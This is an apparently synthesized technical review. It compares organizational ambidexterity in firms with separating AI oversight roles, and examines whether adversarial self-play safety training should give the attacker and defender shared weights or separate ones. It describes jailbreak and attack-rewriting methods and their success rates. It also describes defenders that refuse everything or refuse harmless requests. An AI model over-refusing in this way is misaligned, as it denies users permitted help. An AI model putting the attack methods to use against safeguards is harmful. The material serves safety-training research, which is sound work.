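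Gibson and Birkinshaw's survey does not show that one flexible unit is better than two separate ones, because it did not compare its units with firms that had split exploration from exploitation. They argue that separation duplicates effort, weakens integration and lowers morale in the unit that only exploits, but concede that exploitation typically crowds out exploration when one unit does both. The link between a supportive setting and ambidexterity is also partial, because the only difference they report is that the mainly aligned group had a less supportive setting than the other three. Many firms combine the two approaches, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* names Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel as examples.

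### Switching over time

In *Sailing into the wind*, Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012) compared well-known cases of firms that pursued both activities at once with cases of firms that alternated between them, which they call vacillation. The cases suggest that vacillation may lead to better long-run performance, while pursuing both activities at once adds a smaller benefit within the longer phases. Boumgarden and colleagues therefore regard the two approaches as complements. Famous cases can show how a strategy works, but they are a poor basis for judging how often it works, because firms that switched and failed are less likely to become famous.

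In a later, larger test, *An empirical examination of vacillation theory*, Kang, Kang and Kim (2017) used patents to measure how often firms shifted between seeking new knowledge and extending what they had, and how large the shifts were. Firms did worse when they shifted too rarely or too often, and when the shifts were too small or too large. But patents record what a firm's researchers worked on, which can change without the firm reorganizing anyone.

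The theory behind these studies depends on habits changing more slowly than formal structure. When a firm reorganizes, its formal structure changes at once, but people keep their old contacts and ways of working for some time. A firm that has just moved from exploring to exploiting therefore keeps some of its explorers' habits and can do both for a while. The old habits fade if the firm waits too long to switch back, and neither set of habits has time to form if it switches constantly.

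Geerts and colleagues note that alternation may suit small firms better than large ones, because a large firm's many businesses need to explore at different times. More recently, researchers have also studied combinations of separation and alternation, as in *Combining Structural and Sequential Ambidexterity* (Sun, Rong and colleagues, 2023).

### Whether balance improves performance

Fourné and colleagues measured whether firms balanced the two activities, but balance matters commercially only if it makes firms more successful. *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, an early study of 206 manufacturing firms, found that sales grew faster in firms that combined exploratory and exploitative innovation. But *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) reports that when Junni and colleagues (2013) pooled the research, they found a correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity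 and performance. A correlation that small accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in performance. Junni and colleagues also found stronger effects in studies that relied on perceived performance, which fits the shrinking gap in Gibson and Birkinshaw's second analysis.

Mathias (2014), in *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance*, pooled 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms. Exploration and exploitation each had strong effects on performance, but ambidexterity, or doing both, had a weaker effect than concentrating on either one. If that is right, a structure that helps a firm balance the two may not make it more successful. A security team has less freedom to specialize than a firm, because someone has to check a finder's flags before they are of much use.

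Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers combine a firm's scores on the two activities. Some subtract one score from the other and treat a small gap as balance, while others multiply the scores. On a seven-point scale, a firm that scores 2 on both activities and a firm that scores 6 on both have the same gap, zero, but their products are 4 and 36. A firm that scores 7 and 3 is less balanced by subtraction than a firm that scores 4 on both, but it has a higher product, 21 compared with 16. Researchers studying the same firms could therefore disagree about which ones are ambidextrous.

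Kerry and DeSimone argue that both methods miss how the activities reinforce each other. Suppose exploration alone accounts for 10% of the variation in performance, exploitation alone for another 10%, and the two together for 14%. Six percentage points are then common to both activities, and adding the separate figures counts them twice. In their synthesis of 50 studies, this common part was larger than the part unique to either activity. That is consistent with each activity helping the other, but competent management could also raise both, and managers who rate generously could inflate the scores for both.

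Two other meta-analyses suggest that no single figure can capture how ambidexterity affects performance. *Ambidexterity and innovation*, which covers 330 studies, disputes that the effect is direct and finds that it comes through innovation. *Factors affecting the effect of exploitation and exploration on performance* pools 102 studies and finds that the effects depend on circumstances such as region, sector and firm size, and on how researchers measured performance.

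### Firms choose their own structures

Even with perfect measures, these studies would have trouble showing what separation causes, because firms choose whether to separate. Suppose 200 firms all want to innovate. Half are well funded and half are poorly funded. Whatever their structure, the well-funded firms succeed 60% of the time and the poorly funded ones 20% of the time. If 80 of the well-funded firms and 20 of the poorly funded ones set up separate units, 52% of the firms with separate units will succeed, compared with 28% of the others. Separation has no effect in this example, and the difference arises only because more of the firms that separated were well funded.

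Researchers can adjust for differences such as funding if they have measured them, but good judgment among managers is harder to measure. Pooling studies doesn't remove a bias they all share. Kerry and DeSimone say that studies in this field usually survey firms only once, which also makes it unclear whether having a separate research unit made a firm profitable or being profitable let the firm afford one.

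A developer testing models can avoid this problem by giving every arrangement the same code to review, so direct experiments are much better evidence about models than any survey of firms. The studies of firms still help identify what separation might change, and the developer can then check each of their reasons against how models work.

### Pay, status and culture

Many of the difficulties in these firms came from what people stood to gain or lose. USA Today's print executives had little reason to help a unit that competed with them for money, and reporters were reluctant to share stories. Once trained, a model run from a prompt has no salary or promotion at stake, and a confirmer does not lose status when a finder's flag turns out to be right. These conflicts of interest are therefore no reason to use two models instead of one.

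The people who operate the models do have careers and budgets, however. If one team earns credit for the number of vulnerabilities it reports and also writes the confirmer's instructions, it has a reason to make those instructions lenient. Using a second model would not remove that reason, but having another team write the instructions might, even if both teams use the same model.

Another reason that largely doesn't apply to models is that firms' cultures change slowly. At the French company with three of the best units in Gibson and Birkinshaw's study, managers spent about a decade adding discipline and ambitious goals to an older culture of trust. A model can receive a new role prompt instantly. If frequent switching disrupts firms because they have to reorganize, a model could switch roles for every code change without that disruption.

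But instant switching also removes the benefit that vacillation theory predicts, because a fresh session keeps nothing from the previous role, so old and new habits never overlap. The closest equivalent is the earlier conversation, which stays in the session if a model finds a flaw and then confirms it there. The operator can choose to keep that conversation or start again, whereas managers can't choose to erase the habits and contacts that people in a firm carry over.

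### Reward in training

Training gives models the closest thing they have to incentives and habits. A model rewarded in training for careful, well-supported reports may remain somewhat cautious when prompted for wild suspicions, much as people in March's account return to what has worked before.

A separate department lets a firm reward and train people for one activity without changing how it rewards and trains everyone else. The nearest equivalent for models is a separate adapter or set of weights for each role. Two role prompts on one trained model are more like one employee with two job descriptions. The evidence for structural separation in firms is therefore more relevant to how developers train models than to how users prompt them.

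The comparison is still loose, because a company can hire inventive people, while a developer has to produce the habits it wants through training. Training one model for both roles may also help it in each, if learning to find flaws makes it better at judging them. The firm studies can't show whether that benefit would outweigh any conflict between the roles.

### Handing over information

Separate departments have to tell each other what they know, and so do separate models. Geerts and colleagues expect proximity to help because engineers struggle to pass on knowledge they can't easily put into words. A model's conversation is already in writing, so a second session can receive an exact copy. But sharing the whole conversation undoes part of the separation, and if the first session sends only a flag, the confirming session has to work out the context again.

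If the finder read 200 files before it flagged one line, an operator could try an intermediate option and give the confirmer a list of the 20 relevant files without the finder's conclusions. This resembles the moderate links in the simulation that Geerts and colleagues describe, although the best amount of linking may be very different for a model than for a firm.

Someone also has to adjust the arrangement when it works badly. In the projects Zimmermann and colleagues studied, frontline managers did this as part of their daily work. A system with fixed prompts will not detect that its confirmer is rejecting a whole class of real flaws unless its designers have built in a way to check. Engineers could do part of the managers' job by reading a sample of rejected flags and revising the instructions.

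### Copies are cheap but alike

Cost may discourage service firms from setting up a separate unit, since it requires more staff and often duplicates work. With a model, the second unit can be just another session, which the operator pays for only while it runs, so cost is a much weaker objection to separate sessions. Training separate models is still expensive, as is using a more capable outside model.

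However, when a firm creates a new unit, it usually changes the people as well as the structure. USA Today brought in outsiders for its online service, and the people who later replaced them were younger on average than the newspaper's reporters. Each of Ciba Vision's project teams hired its own staff, and one team worked in Germany. The studies therefore can't separate the benefit of a new unit from the benefit of different people. Running the same model in two sessions reproduces only the change in structure.

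If two people each miss 10% of flaws independently, they will both miss only 1% of flaws, whereas two copies of a model that miss exactly the same flaws will together still miss 10%. The copies won't match perfectly, because a model's output is partly random and the prompts may focus them on different things. But they share the base model's gaps, so running more copies is like adding members to March's simulation who already hold the same beliefs as everyone else.

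This weakens the case for expecting two prompted copies of one model to do as well as two departments. Separate units may have succeeded mainly because they had different people, in which case two models with different training would be a better equivalent. Or they may have succeeded mainly because separation protected people from the effects of pay and office politics, which a prompted model doesn't need protection from.

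### Exploring and exploiting are not opposites

The analogy also depends on which oversight roles are in conflict. Exploration and exploitation compete for time and money, but they can support each other, because a firm profits from its discoveries and uses those profits to look for more. In Gibson and Birkinshaw's survey, alignment and adaptability had a correlation of 0.50, although generous raters may account for some of it. Blindenbach-Driessen and van den Ende found that firms with a dedicated unit did more exploration and more exploitation.

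A finder and a confirmer whose only conflict is over the threshold have a similar relationship. The finder learns from each confirmed flaw what to look for next, and more good suspicions give the confirmer more real flaws to pass on. The evidence from firms is most relevant to pairs like this, and it offers some support for separate roles with good links between them.

Training can reward attack and defense as opposites, as in Liu and colleagues' zero-sum game. A firm's two units are rarely opposed so strictly. The closest case in these studies is a new product designed to replace one the firm already sells, since it succeeds directly at the old product's expense. This was the only situation in which O'Reilly and Tushman found no advantage for separate units. The finding rests on only about two successes among the projects inside existing departments, so it is too weak to count against separating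 attackers from defenders. But it also gives no reason to assume that separation helps most where aims conflict most.

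## The mathematics of training attacker and defender in one set of weights

In self-play training, an attacker and a defender learn by playing against each other. Liu and colleagues use the shared-weight form, in which one model plays both roles. Researchers have made two theoretical criticisms of this method: that the game can reward a useless defender, and that the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Only the second criticism is relevant to whether to use one set of weights or two.

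### The game and its equilibria

A judge gives each exchange a score, r. The defender receives r and the attacker receives −r. In the idealized game that Liu and colleagues analyze, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. If it answered some prompt unsafely, an attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the attacker at equilibrium must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

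The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually answer with some randomness, and the same argument then shows only that the average score on each prompt is not negative. A defender that gives a helpful answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten, and an unsafe one worth −1 otherwise, averages 0.35 on that prompt. An attacker that can limit the defender's average to 0 with another prompt has no reason to use this one. The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

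La Malfa and colleagues object that a safe defender may be useless. Suppose the attacker asks only for working malware, and the defender scores −1 for helping and 0 for refusing. A defender that refuses everything cannot do better against this attacker, and no prompt can push its score below 0. The two are therefore at equilibrium, even though the defender would also refuse a request for a soup recipe. The attacker is also at equilibrium with an ideal defender that refuses to write malware and answers everything else as helpfully as possible. Both defenders score 0 against this attacker, so training on this score does not favor the useful one.

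*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to conversations in which the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless. The defender scores −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise, and always refusing is again an equilibrium.

These results follow from the payoffs and hold for separate models too. Both proofs let the attacker and defender choose their strategies independently, as two models would. The experiments in *Reflections and Fragments* used separate adapters for the two roles, and the trained defenders still generally refused more harmless requests than the base models did.

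Liu and colleagues' refusal score can remove the useless equilibrium because it changes the payoffs, penalizing the defender for refusing harmless requests. If the scores for harm and for refusal are each worth 1 point, refusing a harmless request earns 1 point for avoiding harm and loses 1 for the refusal, a total of 0, while answering it properly earns 2. A defender that refuses everything can then improve, provided the attacker sends some harmless requests. The attacker has good reason to send them to such a defender, because refusing a harmful request would earn the defender 2 points.

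Developers can decide separately whether the attacker and defender share weights and whether their rewards sum to zero. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models instead of shared weights and allows rewards that do not sum to zero.

### Whether the two updates collide

La Malfa and colleagues' other argument does concern shared weights. Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises a score fastest. They argue that the attacker's and defender's gradients conflict when applied to the same weights, and that the model settles into a "stagnant middle ground" where it plays neither role well.

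The equations of La Malfa and colleagues need a correction. They define the defender's objective as the average of r when the model plays both roles, and the attacker's as the average of −r over the same exchanges. Each objective is the negative of the other, so their full gradients cancel and the weights would never change. The update they write down is not zero because it includes only part of each gradient. The average score depends on the weights through both the prompts the model writes and the answers it gives, but their update for each role includes only the effect of the text written in that role.

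Self-play systems train this way. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), for example, has one model play both sides of a language game and holds the defender fixed while computing the attacker's gradient.

Let g be the reward-weighted gradient of the defender's answers, which is the direction that makes each answer more likely, multiplied by r and averaged over all exchanges. Let h be the same quantity for the attacker's prompts. The defender improves by moving along g, and the attacker improves by moving along −h because it receives −r. When the two share weights, their updates add up to g − h.

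To see how much each role learns from this update, hold its opponent fixed. For a small step, a role's gain is proportional to the dot product of its own gradient and the step. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.)

**Defender's gain: g·(g − h) = |g|² − g·h**

**Attacker's gain: −h·(g − h) = |h|² − g·h**

Here |g|² is the squared length of g. If each role has its own weights, the attacker's step does not change the defender's weights, and the gains are |g|² and |h|². The gains with shared weights differ from these only by the interference term g·h, which is the same for both roles.

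Sharing weights can hurt both roles or help both. For example, suppose a model has two weights and g = (1, 0). If h = (0.6, 0.8), then g·h is 0.6, and sharing cuts each role's gain from 1 to 0.4. If h = (−0.6, 0.8), then g·h is −0.6, and sharing raises each role's gain from 1 to 1.6.

The term is positive when a change that makes the model a better defender also makes it a worse attacker. A general reluctance to write about weapons might have both effects. The term is negative when a change makes the model better at both roles, as a better understanding of how people disguise harmful requests might.

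Training the attacker and defender in one set of weights causes interference only if a change to one role affects the other through those weights. La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a failed attack, after which the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack prompt less likely. This example doesn't by itself show interference, because an attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop an attack that failed.

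The concern is best justified in the extreme case where g equals h. The shared update is then zero and training stops, although each role could still improve on its own. That point is not an equilibrium, so the safety theorem does not apply to it. With separate weights, training stops only when neither role can improve with a small step.

Interference is hard to detect from the scores during training. When both roles update at once, the average r changes by the defender's gain minus the attacker's. With shared weights, the g·h terms in the two gains cancel, so the change is |g|² − |h|², the same as with separate weights. In the harmful example, both roles learn at 40% of the normal rate, but this slowdown is not visible in the attack success rate. To detect it, a developer has to test each role against a fixed opponent.

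### Reducing interference without separating the weights

A developer can change how much each role counts, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses shared weights, has a setting for this. In the harmful example, halving the attacker's share makes the step g − 0.5h. The defender's gain rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the attacker's becomes −0.1, so the attacker gets worse and gives the defender less to learn from. Liu and colleagues rescale each role's scores separately and call this critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards. Rescaling may help by keeping one role's update from dominating the other's.

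Another option is to remove the conflicting part of each update. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues (2020) that does this whenever two gradients point in partly opposite directions. In the example, it raises both gains from 0.4 to 0.64, still less than the 1 that separate weights would give. The paper also cites large studies in which ordinary training did as well as such specialized methods once researchers had tuned how much each task counted.

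### Why the interference might be small

How much g·h matters depends on its size relative to |g|² and |h|². Researchers usually report the cosine, which is g·h divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular.

Role prompts could bring the cosine between the two roles' gradients near zero. In a typical layer of a language model, each word's contribution to the gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal coming back. The dot product of two contributions is therefore the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals, which is zero if either pair is orthogonal. Instructions to attack or defend change the inputs, so the two roles may train largely different directions in the same weights.

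A larger model has more room to keep the two roles' gradients separate. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions and about 0.001 in a million. But real gradients are not random. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* finds consistently positive and fairly high cosines between gradients from different wordings of the same task, so a new prompt alone does not guarantee separation. Attack and defense differ in much more than wording, which should bring the cosine between their gradients closer to zero.

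The training method also affects how closely the weight changes from different tasks align. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic and coding, and compared the total weight changes from each task. The cosines between tasks were around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning, and between about 0.1 and 1 in absolute value with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

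Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how reinforcement learning scores answers. In the version they used, the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A change to the weights that would make all four answers more likely by the same amount cancels out, and much of what different tasks have in common may consist of such changes. However, failure at one of these tasks never raised the score on another, so the result may not carry over to an attacker and a defender.

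Conflicts between task gradients do occur in practice. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured an average cosine of −0.13 between one model's gradients for understanding images and its gradients for generating them. The interference predicted from the gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed interference.

### Measurements of attacker and defender

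*Reflections and Fragments* used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, as both attacker and defender, and computed the update each role would have made to the shared weights. On 250 harmful requests, the average cosine between the two updates was −0.010. The attacker's update is −h, so the cosine between g and h was +0.010, and sharing weights hurt both roles slightly. If g and h are equally long, each role's gain falls from 1 to 0.99.

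The effect is small but probably not due to chance. The updates conflicted in two thirds of the individual exchanges, whereas unrelated updates would conflict in half. The gradients covered 1.28 billion weights but behaved as if they had only about 100,000 independent dimensions. With that many dimensions, the cosine between unrelated gradients is typically around 0.003 in magnitude.

The algebra for a single exchange suggests where the conflict comes from. Let u be the direction that makes the answer more likely and v the direction that makes the prompt more likely. Then g = ru and h = rv, so g·h = r²(u·v). Because r² is never negative, the sign depends only on whether the prompt and the answer are related as text, not on who won. Training both roles to repeat their own words, with no rewards, gave a cosine of +0.059. The algebra then predicts a conflict of about −0.059 when both roles are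 scored only on the final verdict, and the measured value was −0.057. The study's usual rewards, which also give credit for each turn, reduced the conflict to −0.010.

But a training step averages many exchanges, so most of the attacker-defender pairs that make up g·h come from different exchanges. For those pairs, the average cosine between the roles' updates was +0.00095, slightly in the helpful direction. In a step with ten exchanges, 90 of the 100 pairs come from different exchanges. If all the gradients were equally long, those 90 would cancel about 86% of the conflict among the 10 same-exchange pairs. The +0.00095 average is small enough that it could be due to chance, so whether sharing hurts or helps over a whole step remains uncertain.

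Separate adapters eliminate the interference, but the roles still affect each other through the game, since the attacker's prompts determine what the defender trains on. *Reflections and Fragments* makes the same distinction in its proof.

These measurements cover one model and mostly reflect its state before self-play training. When the researchers calculated what their trained adapters' updates would do to shared weights, the conflict on harmful requests was about half as large. A loss of 1% to 6% of each step's progress seems too small to explain why La Malfa and colleagues' attackers with separate adapters succeeded at least roughly twice as often as attackers trained in shared weights. Those attackers were much smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and the roles may interfere more at that size. But adapters also change how many weights training can alter and how far the model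 can drift from its starting point, which could also explain the better attacks.

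## Training experiments with shared and separate attackers and defenders

Even slight interference between the roles at each training step could add up over hundreds of steps, so it is also worth training whole systems and comparing the resulting attackers and defenders. Ideally, the two systems would have the same prompts, judge, rewards and number of trainable weights, and the roles would share weights in only one of them. In each experiment below, the system with separate roles also differs from the shared one in other ways, and those differences sometimes explain most of the result.

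Most of the results are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response. A lower rate means a safer defender.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which the attacker and defender share weights. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and a version of that Llama model that rarely refuses anything. Training uses 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The defender receives half of each kind unchanged and the other half rewritten by the attacker. WildGuard, a separate model with 7 billion weights, labels the results.

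Liu and colleagues rescale scores separately for each role, a step they call critical. They subtract the role's average score and divide by its standard deviation. In a simplified example, attacks succeed in one exchange out of ten, and the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. The attacker's average is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so a successful attack gets a weight of 3 and a failed one a weight of −0.33. If training pooled the two roles' scores, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the weights would be 1 and −1. Because nine attacks in ten fail, the attacker would then mostly learn to avoid whatever it had just written. With separate rescaling, the rare successes have as much total weight as the many failures. None of the six training variants they compare omits this step, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

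Some of those variants train only one role. In attacker-only training, the defender never changes, so the attacker tends to find one approach that works and repeat it. In self-play, the defender keeps learning, which forces the attacker to look for new approaches. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each system into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks from attacker-only training, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

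In defender-only training, the model learns from a fixed set of attacks. The table compares it with self-play on two tests. WildJailbreak also supplied the training requests, and HarmBench combines harmful requests with attacks from many published methods. Both kinds of training included practice on ordinary conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender-only | HarmBench, self-play |
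|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak at every size, but the two methods were about equal on HarmBench. Without the conversation practice, self-play had a larger advantage. At 7B, for example, the HarmBench rate was 7.6% after self-play and 13.2% after defender-only training. But both of those models became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

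These comparisons show what a defender gains from an attacker that adapts. They don't test whether the attacker should share the defender's weights, because none of the variants trains an attacker with its own weights.

One visible side effect of sharing was that the attacker in Llama models occasionally began refusing to write attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety training leaking into the attacker role, and saw it in fewer than 10% of checkpoints (saved versions of a model). It did not obviously harm the defender. At one checkpoint where the attacker had begun to refuse, 26% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 33% at another where it had not. The first checkpoint also complied with fewer harmless prompts, 81% compared with 84%. Differences of this size are common between checkpoints.

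### What sharing saves

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model. The first is that a second model would double the memory needed or force the developer to keep moving weights on and off the GPUs. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's records. A model with 7 billion weights therefore takes about 112 gigabytes, not counting the text it is processing, and a second model takes another 112. The H200 GPUs in these experiments hold 141 gigabytes each.

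Adapters avoid most of this memory use. A frozen base model needs no gradients or optimizer state, so 7 billion weights take only about 14 gigabytes. La Malfa and colleagues report that their smaller adapter setting adds about 80 million trainable weights to the 7B model, and training these would take another 1.3 gigabytes. Memory is therefore a strong argument against fully training two models but a weak one against training two adapters.

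Adapters do not obviously save time, however, because the system still has to write and judge every attack and answer. A 100-step adapter run with a 7B model took about two and a half hours on three GPUs, while Liu and colleagues' self-play runs at that size took two to three hours on four GPUs. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, mainly because the attacker's rewrites increased the number of training examples by half.

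Their second reason is that a model that attacks itself can find its own blind spots, whereas training against an outside attacker may overfit the defender to that attacker. But separate adapters and separately trained copies of one model also start with the same blind spots, so this is only an argument for giving the attacker and defender a common starting point.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

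La Malfa and colleagues call their system of separate adapters Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They adapted the Self-RedTeam code, kept the prompts, the judge and the main rewards, and used the same three sizes of Qwen2.5. Their comparison is therefore the closest to the ideal experiment.

To test the attackers, the researchers had each one rewrite 100 harmful requests, then sent the rewritten requests to the untrained base model. GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers gave substantive harmful help. At 3B, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 18%. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

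Part of the 3B gap arose because the shared attacker often failed to produce a usable prompt, according to GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks. This was a much smaller problem at 7B, where the shared attacker usually wrote coherent prompts that the base model refused. The adapter attackers also wrote much longer attacks at 7B, averaging 251 tokens (word pieces), compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. At 14B, the averages were 136 and 122.

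La Malfa and colleagues then set each method's attacker against the other method's defender. The adapter attackers beat the Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the Self-RedTeam attackers beat the adapter defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. They conclude that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, but it also faced the stronger attacker. Comparing each result with the same attacker's success against the base model is one way to allow for this. At 7B, the Self-RedTeam defender cut its opponent's success by a quarter, from 24% to 18%, and the adapter defender cut its opponent's by a third, from 9% to 6%. With 100 requests, those reductions are too similar to rank the defenders. At 3B, the reductions were about a half and two thirds, which favors the adapter defender somewhat more.

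The benchmark results are a better measure of the defenders. In the table, "shared" means Self-RedTeam, "adapters" means separate adapters, and lower is better for every result. WildGuardTest has both disguised and plain harmful requests, and DAN is a set of widely circulated attack prompts.

| Test | 3B shared | 3B adapters | 7B shared | 7B adapters | 14B shared | 14B adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
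| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

The adapter defender is clearly better at 3B. At 7B the results are mixed, and at 14B it is behind on four of the five tests. It does better at every size on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. (The main results table in the paper has that column under the wrong heading, as an attack success rate. The appendix gives it as the share of requests refused, so higher is better.)

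The two methods differ in how much of the model they train, which could explain this pattern. Self-RedTeam changes every weight, and this seems to have damaged the smallest model, whose average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%. The model with adapters scored 73.8%. At 14B, neither method changed reasoning accuracy much. A frozen base may protect a small model from damage that a larger one can withstand, whether or not the attacker and defender share an adapter. A less simple explanation is that interference between the roles is the main problem with sharing, and that larger models have more room to keep the roles apart.

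La Malfa and colleagues also used a learning rate three times higher for the defender than for the attacker, and both rates were higher than the starting rate that Liu and colleagues used. They tried several adapter sizes and training lengths, and the best setting varied with the size of the model. One 7B run collapsed. After 100 steps with the larger adapter, its defender gave harmful answers to 98% of HarmBench attacks and complied with only 3% of harmless requests on another test. Reporting the better runs is reasonable if the aim is to show what a method can do, but it biases a comparison with a single released model in the method's favor.

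Training one adapter in both roles, with everything else unchanged, would largely show whether sharing weakens attackers. If the resulting attackers were as weak as Self-RedTeam's, sharing would be the likely cause. If they were as strong as the attackers with their own adapter, the improvement over Self-RedTeam would be due to the frozen base or the new settings.

### Two models and a different game

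The largest improvement over Self-RedTeam comes from AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which trains the attacker and defender as two full models at the same time. On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attacks succeeded against AdvGame's defender 4.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 31.6% for the original model. The defender still complied with 94.4% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 98.4%.

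But AdvGame changes several things besides the weights:

- **The game.** The rewards do not sum to zero. If the attacker earned whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the wrong kind of response: compliance with a harmful request, or a deflection of a harmless one.
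- **The judge.** A model with 32 billion weights compares two responses and picks the better one. Self-RedTeam's smaller judge labels each response by itself. Language models tend to be better at comparing answers than at giving them consistent scores.
- **The sampling.** The prompts and answers used in training come from a running average of recent versions of each model. Self-RedTeam uses the latest version, which can make training less stable.

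The paper tests some of these changes separately. All the rows below except the first two use separate models.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
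| AdvGame, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Closest variant to Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Separate weights are not enough to produce AdvGame's results. Without the running average, AdvGame's defender does worse than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it has its own weights. Training without the paired comparisons also removes most of the HarmBench gain.

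The last row is the fairest comparison with Self-RedTeam. This variant has separate models and the new rewards, but it is trained on individual scores with an algorithm much like Self-RedTeam's. Its HarmBench rate is 14.9%, which leaves only 1.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. A 1.9-point difference could be chance even with 1,500 attack prompts, the number that Liu and colleagues use.

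The same variant does better on some other tests. It nearly halves the WildJailbreak rate, and PAIR, a method that keeps revising an attack until it works, succeeds against it 15.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. On plain HarmBench requests, with no attack added, the variant does worse, giving harmful answers 8.4% of the time compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam. The published results don't show whether the gains come from the separate weights, the new rewards or the larger judge.

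The results on Llama 3.1 are even harder to interpret. The closest variant has a HarmBench rate of 1.7%, compared with 14.9% for Self-RedTeam. But it complied with only 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing too often.

The variant most informative about sharing trains its attacker only to produce output in the required format, not to attack better. Its defender still has a HarmBench rate of 5.1%, almost as low as the full system's 4.7%. The main objection to shared weights is that they weaken the attacker and so give the defender less useful practice. If an attacker that never improves trains the defender nearly as well, weaker attacks can't explain much of the HarmBench gap. They may matter more on WildJailbreak, where the rate rises from 8.5% for the full system to 16.6% for this variant.

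This comparison is limited because an attacker with its own frozen skills at least keeps them, while a shared attacker can end up worse than it started, as the refusing Llama attackers did. AdvGame's attacker avoided this on Llama because it started from a version without safety training. A shared-weight system could start from that version too, but its defender would then have to learn to refuse from scratch.

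Scores from different papers should not be combined to fill these gaps. All three papers report a HarmBench rate of about 16% for Self-RedTeam's 7B model, but their DAN rates for it are 22%, 42% and 36%. Differences in the judge or the test setup can evidently matter as much as differences in training.

### Giving the attacker a head start

Separate weights also let a developer prepare the attacker in ways that would be risky for a defender. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so before self-play they trained the attacker to imitate examples of successful rewriting. These examples covered 20 strategies and included 8,800 harmful prompts, with reasoning written by another model. The defender started as the ordinary base model and never trained on them.

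The two models then take turns learning, each while the other stays fixed. This can also save memory, because only the model that is learning needs gradients and an active optimizer. The safety rewards still sum to zero, as in Self-RedTeam.

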